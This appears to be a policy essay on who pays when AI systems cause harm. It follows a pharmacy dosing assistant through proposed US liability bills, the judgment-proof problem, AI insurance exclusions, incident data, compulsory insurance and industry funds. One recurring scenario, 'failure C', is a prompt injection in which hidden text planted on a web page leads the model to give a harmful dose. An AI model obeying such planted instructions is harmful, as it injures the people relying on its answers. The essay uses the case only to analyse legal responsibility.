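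Banning one defence doesn't create a claim. If an agent hacks a wholesaler and no existing law makes the model provider or the deployer liable, the wholesaler's lawsuit would still fail. The Future of Life Institute's bills contain the same ban but also add a new basis for liability.

Congress could also override state laws, and the proposals differ on how much. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would replace state rules on model development for three years but keep those on deployment. It would also preserve common-law claims, including product liability, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The patient could therefore still bring these claims against both companies.

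### The argument over a liability shield

The Trump administration has changed its emphasis. According to The Fulcrum, the administration said in its March 2026 policy framework that developers shouldn't be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability. Stanciuc reports that by September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, also prefers existing liability law to new rules.

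These positions can be reconciled if developers are liable for their own faults but not for other people's misuse. That distinction is hard to apply to Failure C, because an outsider misused the model by planting hidden text on a web page, but the attack worked because the model followed the instructions in it. The provider has a good defence under the March framework but should be liable under Bessent's principle.

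Eastland reports that on 9 October the president's new AI task force warned companies that they must "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models. The task force didn't specify the consequences of refusing. Refusal might displease the White House, but a victim would still need a law to sue under.

There is a reasonable case for using liability first. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that lawsuits under existing law are a key route to compensation while federal legislation moves slowly. But harms that existing statutes and precedents don't cover require new law, so calling for developer liability while opposing new legislation doesn't work for those harms.

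Treasury Secretary Bessent has accused the AI companies of wanting to escape liability. He said in an interview that they warn of a possible catastrophe while asking the government to "take the liability off of our hands" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). Senator Hawley made a similar accusation, but he complained that the companies want an exemption from antitrust law and the chance to write their own regulations (LaCasse).

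An antitrust exemption would let competing companies agree to slow down or share safety measures without risking a collusion case. Unlike a liability shield, it wouldn't stop a patient from suing over a wrong dose. Preserving injured people's claims is therefore not a reason to refuse the exemption, though there may be other good reasons.

In their own statements in these reports, the companies don't ask for immunity from injury claims. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, with the government helping to coordinate binding safety standards. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". AI executives signed a commitment at the White House that makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely, and President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Neither the statements nor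 the commitment includes a promise to compensate anyone. The companies' standard contracts show how they prefer to divide losses when they write the terms.

Bessent's worry has some basis. A company that has passed a government test could ask courts to treat the result as proof of reasonable care, and a statute could even make it a complete defence. The AI LEAD Act sensibly treats following a safety rule only as evidence in the company's favour, while breaking the rule makes the product defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. Congress can therefore regulate developers without relieving them of liability.

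### Who pays for the three failures

The table shows how four of the designs would apply to the pharmacy chain, which built its own assistant, if the provider's model is a frontier model. The RISE Act covers only professional use, so for that bill the table also assumes that a pharmacist asked the assistant and passed on the answer.

| Failure | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute: product bill | Future of Life Institute: catastrophe bill | RISE Act |
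|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new model version | Provider; the chain may also owe the patient as the assistant's developer | Patient can probably collect from either; provider bears most or all of the cost | Provider, if the harm reaches the threshold; otherwise existing law decides | Pharmacy if careless; otherwise the patient, unless the provider was reckless or broke the disclosure rules |
| B: old leaflets, no pharmacist | Probably the chain, as the assistant's developer | Pharmacy | Existing law, so the pharmacy | Pharmacy |
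| C: planted instruction | Probably both, each for its own portion | Patient can probably collect from either; the companies split the cost by contribution | As in failure A | As in failure A |

Failure B is the easy case, except that the second pharmacy, which bought its assistant, would probably avoid liability under the AI LEAD Act and face only a state negligence claim. The designs differ most on failure A. The RISE Act can leave that loss with the patient, who had no way to prevent it. The AI LEAD Act puts the loss on the provider, but may let the provider shift it back to the pharmacy through an indemnity.

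The Institute's product bill avoids both problems by letting the patient choose whom to sue and voiding contracts that would shift the provider's share. It divides the final cost by each company's contribution to the harm, which isn't quite the same as dividing it by who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In failure C, the attacker's text, the model's compliance with it and the pharmacy's open list of websites all contributed. A court would still have to decide how much weight to give a precaution the pharmacy could have taken in an afternoon.

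## Whether the liable company can pay

If a company owes a patient €1,000,000 for an overdose but has only €200,000, she loses the other €800,000. The company also had less reason to prevent the overdose, because it could never lose more than it owned. Shavell (1986) worked out the consequences of this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

### Why a company with little to lose takes less care

A company with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In the earlier two-party example, an assistant had an 8% chance of causing €1,000,000 of harm, and a human check costing €14,000 cut the chance to 5%. In the table, only the deployer is liable, liability is strict and the provider does no testing.

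| Deployer's assets | Expected payment without the check | Cost of the check plus expected payment | Does it check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | €16,000 | €14,000 + €10,000 = €24,000 | No |
| €600,000 | €48,000 | €14,000 + €30,000 = €44,000 | Yes |
| €1,000,000 | €80,000 | €14,000 + €50,000 = €64,000 | Yes |

The check prevents €30,000 of expected harm whoever the deployer is, but it only saves money for a deployer with more than about €467,000 in assets. A poorer deployer is also too willing to use the assistant at all. If the assistant earns it €20,000 a year and its expected payment is €16,000, the deployer expects to profit, even though the expected harm is €80,000.

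Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes care is then not liable at all. The deployer with €200,000 would spend €14,000 on the check to avoid an expected payment of €16,000. But if the provider has tested its model and halved the risk, the deployer's expected payment without the check is only €8,000, so it skips the check again.

### When the provider should pay instead

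One remedy is to extend liability to another party that has assets and some control over what the injurer does. A big provider has the assets. If it were liable instead of the small deployer, it would pay for the €22,000 of testing. As in the earlier example, it could also pay the deployer to carry out the human check, provided it could verify the result.

This is a good argument for making the provider liable in failure A, where a new model version gives wrong doses. It is much weaker in failure B, where the pharmacy connected old leaflets that the provider can't see, although the patient would at least get her money. A compromise is to make the provider pay only what the deployer can't, so that the deployer's assets stay at risk. The AI LEAD Act has a similar rule in the opposite direction, under which the deployer can be liable when the developer is insolvent.

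The harm from a catastrophe could exceed a provider's assets too. Suppose a provider worth €20 billion could cause €200 billion of harm, and €150 million of safety work would cut the chance of that harm by 0.1 percentage points. The work would prevent €200 million of expected harm but save the provider only €20 million in expected liability, so liability alone won't make it do the work. Extending liability further up the chain doesn't help much, because few companies are richer than the big providers and even fewer control how the models behave. The case for direct safety rules is stronger for a catastrophe than for a single overdose.

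### What ordinary insurance covers

Insurance can cover damages that a liable company can't pay, but the companies that most need it have the least reason to buy it. If the provider has tested its model and the deployer with €200,000 uses the human check, full cover would cost that deployer at least €10,000 a year. Adding the cost of the check brings the total to at least €24,000. Without insurance or the check, the deployer's expected loss is only €8,000. Most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the patient.

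Companies that do buy insurance usually have several policies, which cover different kinds of loss.

| Policy | What it usually covers | The patient's claim for liver damage |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation | Covered, unless the policy excludes generative AI or professional advice |
| Professional liability (errors and omissions) | Mistakes in a professional service | Possibly covered, if the assistant's answer counts as part of the pharmacy's service |
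| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' losses when a technology product or service fails | Often not covered, because many of these policies exclude bodily injury |
| Cyber | Data breaches and other security failures | Usually not covered, even in failure C, for the same reason |

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reproduces a chart that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of corporate insurance. The chart marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the gap in coverage, because a risk needs only one policy that covers it, and some policies, such as cyber insurance, aren't expected to cover bodily injury. Coverage for bodily injury from defective AI was still available under general and product liability policies.

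Whether a policy pays can also depend on when the victim sues. General liability policies typically cover accidents that happen during the policy period, whenever the victim sues. Professional policies typically cover claims made during the period, according to David Halbreich, an insurance lawyer interviewed in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026). Suppose a patient takes the overdose in December 2026 and sues in March 2027. If the pharmacy's professional policy gained an AI exclusion when it was renewed in January, the pharmacy may have no cover, even though the accident happened before the exclusion existed.

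### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Many American insurers use standard wording from ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In 2025 ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Verisk describes the broadest, form CG 40 47, as removing cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A pharmacy with that form in its general liability policy would probably have to pay the patient from its own funds.

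The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a wider exclusion, for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a pharmacist misread a prescription without using AI, but the patient's lawyer also blamed an AI assistant, Berkley could try to refuse the whole claim. Courts read exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to make them clear, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, but a court would find it hard to read wording this plain narrowly.

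CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no plans to use its own. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in September researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most customers hadn't checked theirs. Verisk is also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

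Most insurers neither expressly cover nor expressly exclude AI. The RAND researchers think this keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argue that fears about AI being uninsurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right in the long run, but cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and an AI market that took as long would come too late for a patient hurt in 2027.

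### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell cover that mentions AI expressly.

| Insurer | What it covers | Main limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when a model performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | The insurer and customer must agree on a measure first |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of rights in training data, and breaches of the EU AI Act | For companies with their own generative models, not users of services such as ChatGPT |
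| Armilla | Hallucinations, inaccuracies, poor performance and breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Aimed at medium and large companies |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million, with certification and outside tests every quarter |

CSIS calls these products "boutique" because the biggest AI lawsuits run into billions. For a pharmacy facing a €1,000,000 claim, $25 million of cover is plenty. It is less clear whether a small shop can get such a policy at a price it will pay. In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for AI cover. But the head of the American broker CRC Specialty expects harder conversations about budgets, and thinks businesses may not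 buy AI cover until there are real losses (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). The broker's view seems more reliable, since the survey didn't commit anyone to buying a policy.

Insurance limits are a problem for providers. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay writers over pirated books. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent. A captive sets aside the parent's money but adds little outside money to pay claims unless another insurer takes on part of the risk.

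### 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

Insurers set prices from past losses, and few AI losses are on record. In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 16 September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND examined those records using the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and staff compile largely from news reports, and the Database of AI Litigation. Hinton reports the results.

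| | Generative AI cases | Largest group | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incidents | 713 | 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes | 114 |
| Lawsuits | 249 | 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or improper training by developers | 99 |

Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that businesses that use AI "barely register in the data yet". This is because the largest groups of cases are deepfakes and copyright suits, which don't usually involve a business that uses AI, such as a pharmacy. The person behind a deepfake is usually a fraudster or a stranger online, and an author whose book was used to train a model sues the company that trained it.

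Deployers may cause more harm than public incident reports suggest. A fake video of a politician makes the news, but a pharmacy that gives a wrong dose may pay the patient and ask them to keep quiet. Some of these losses reach insurers without appearing in a public database. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that insurers of American law firms are seeing AI claims and rising losses. Famous companies are also easier to notice, and TIME found that incident reports name the major AI companies most often.

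The counts also give every incident equal weight, whatever the loss. A deepfake of executives cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, while another entry may have cost nobody anything. According to the AI Incident Database, mass harm is hard to record as separate incidents, so a model version that injured a thousand patients might appear as a single entry. Atherton (2025) notes in one of the database's roundups that some cases surface late, and the RAND researchers warn that confirmation of incidents is incomplete.

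Another count, in a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo, found over 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI from 2020 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Patent and copyright claims made up only 23% of them, while intellectual property and training claims made up 60% in the RAND figures. The gap is too big to be chance, so the two teams must have defined an AI lawsuit differently. Testudo sells AI insurance and benefits if companies worry about lawsuits, but its count is still a good reason not to base a pharmacy's premium on the RAND percentages.

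### Whether insurers can act as regulators

Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer. Fire insurers founded the body that writes America's model fire codes, and car insurers fund crash tests. CSIS argues that insurance is already the most important regulator of AI use in the United States, because many businesses won't do what they can't insure. Large companies may behave this way, since their customers often demand proof of insurance. But a company with €200,000, which most needs the discipline insurers can impose, may go ahead uninsured, as Shavell's analysis predicts.

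An insurer can act as a regulator only if it can see how careful its customer is. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London insurance market, respondents admitted that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI". Zorz reports that insurers have started asking for more information, including records of bias tests and rules for human review. An insurer could ask the pharmacy for a signed log of the pharmacist's approvals, which is fairly easy to inspect, but judging how well the provider tested a new version of its model would be much harder.

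Halbreich warns that an insurer can later treat such answers as promises and use them to refuse a claim. If the pharmacy states that a pharmacist checks every answer and then drops the check, it may lose its cover, which gives it a strong incentive to keep the check. But if it drops the check anyway, the patient could have a claim against an uninsured company.

The insurer also has to charge careless customers more. Armilla says it does this without a long claims history, by examining a system's design, training data and controls and by following lawsuits, regulation and contracts. Gray Swan's scores could help with the choice of model. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance for lessons about AI, concluded that insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of coverage, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have helped finance ransomware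 by reimbursing ransoms.

CSIS thinks licensed outside verifiers could solve much of this, and Connecticut will license up to five from July 2027. The non-profit Fathom, which developed the idea, sponsored CSIS's paper. The proposal is still sensible, as long as verifiers' income doesn't depend on pleasing the companies they check.

Finally, an insurer must survive losses that affect many customers at once. Suppose it covers a thousand pharmacies, each with a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim, and collects €10 million in annual premiums. If the accidents are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than twenty. If one faulty model version causes them all, it will have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion of claims in the other. The average annual cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs a hundred times its annual premiums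 in reserve.

An insurer can reduce the risk of many claims at once by covering customers of different models. If its customers were split equally among five providers, a faulty version of one provider's model would still cost it €200 million. A single planted instruction that worked on several models, or a court ruling against a common practice, could affect customers of all five.

An insurer that pays the pharmacy's claim would normally take over the pharmacy's right to recover from the provider, and so could press providers to test. But the €60,000 liability cap in the provider's standard terms would limit the insurer's recovery as well as the pharmacy's, leaving the insurer with less leverage.

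### Compulsory insurance, minimum assets and funds

A legislature could require deployers to carry liability insurance, as drivers must. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000, and would save $100 by cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the person must buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000 and the same precaution saves $500.

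The main objection to compulsory insurance is that it works only if the insurer can see how much care the deployer takes. For the pharmacy with a tested model, the human check should cut the premium for full cover from €40,000 to €10,000, so the pharmacy would pay €14,000 for the check. If the insurer can't tell who checks, the premium doesn't change, and even a deployer with €600,000, which would have paid for the check if uninsured, saves nothing by checking. Compulsory insurance would then lead to more overdoses, although more patients would be compensated.

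Requiring deployers in risky fields to carry insurance looks workable once enough insurers sell the cover, since an insurer can inspect, for example, a pharmacist's log. Requiring providers to insure against a catastrophe would be premature, because nobody sells policies that large. At today's limits, a rule demanding tens of billions in private cover would amount to a ban. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has proposed compulsory insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear power industry.

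A minimum capital requirement avoids the problem of unobserved care, because the company's own money stays at risk. But it also excludes companies that ought to be in business. A €1,000,000 minimum would stop the pharmacy with €200,000 from offering an assistant, even if the assistant was worth €50,000 a year to it and, with every precaution, caused only €10,000 of expected harm. Capital rules are much better suited to the few companies that train frontier models than to the thousands that use them. A capital rule for providers should apply to the whole corporate group, or a rich parent company could put the risky work in a poor subsidiary.

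Shavell adds that neither requirement is usually needed when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers will pay less for a dangerous product. That depends on customers knowing about the danger, and people who ask an assistant how many tablets to take don't know about it.

An industry fund could pay when no company or insurer can. The EU's product liability directive allows member states to set one up for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. Americans for Responsible Innovation discusses a broader version that would quickly pay people harmed by AI agents, without anyone having to prove fault. The main objection is that careful companies would pay for careless ones. If every provider contributes the same amount regardless of its record, a provider that skips its €22,000 of testing saves the full amount and shares the cost of the damage with its rivals.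 To prevent this, contributions would have to rise with each company's risk, which again raises the problem of observing how careful each company is.

The closest precedent for covering catastrophes is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which applies to American nuclear plants. Each operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute after a large accident, and the government provides a backstop. CSIS describes an AI version that AIUC and others outlined in July 2026, with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Collecting from every provider after an accident would at least give them a reason to monitor one another.

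A reactor accident happens at one known site, but a faulty model can cause thousands of small losses in different businesses, so the law would have to define which losses count as one catastrophe. A similar question arose after the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017. The drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to its claim of about $1.4 billion, and settled only in January 2024.
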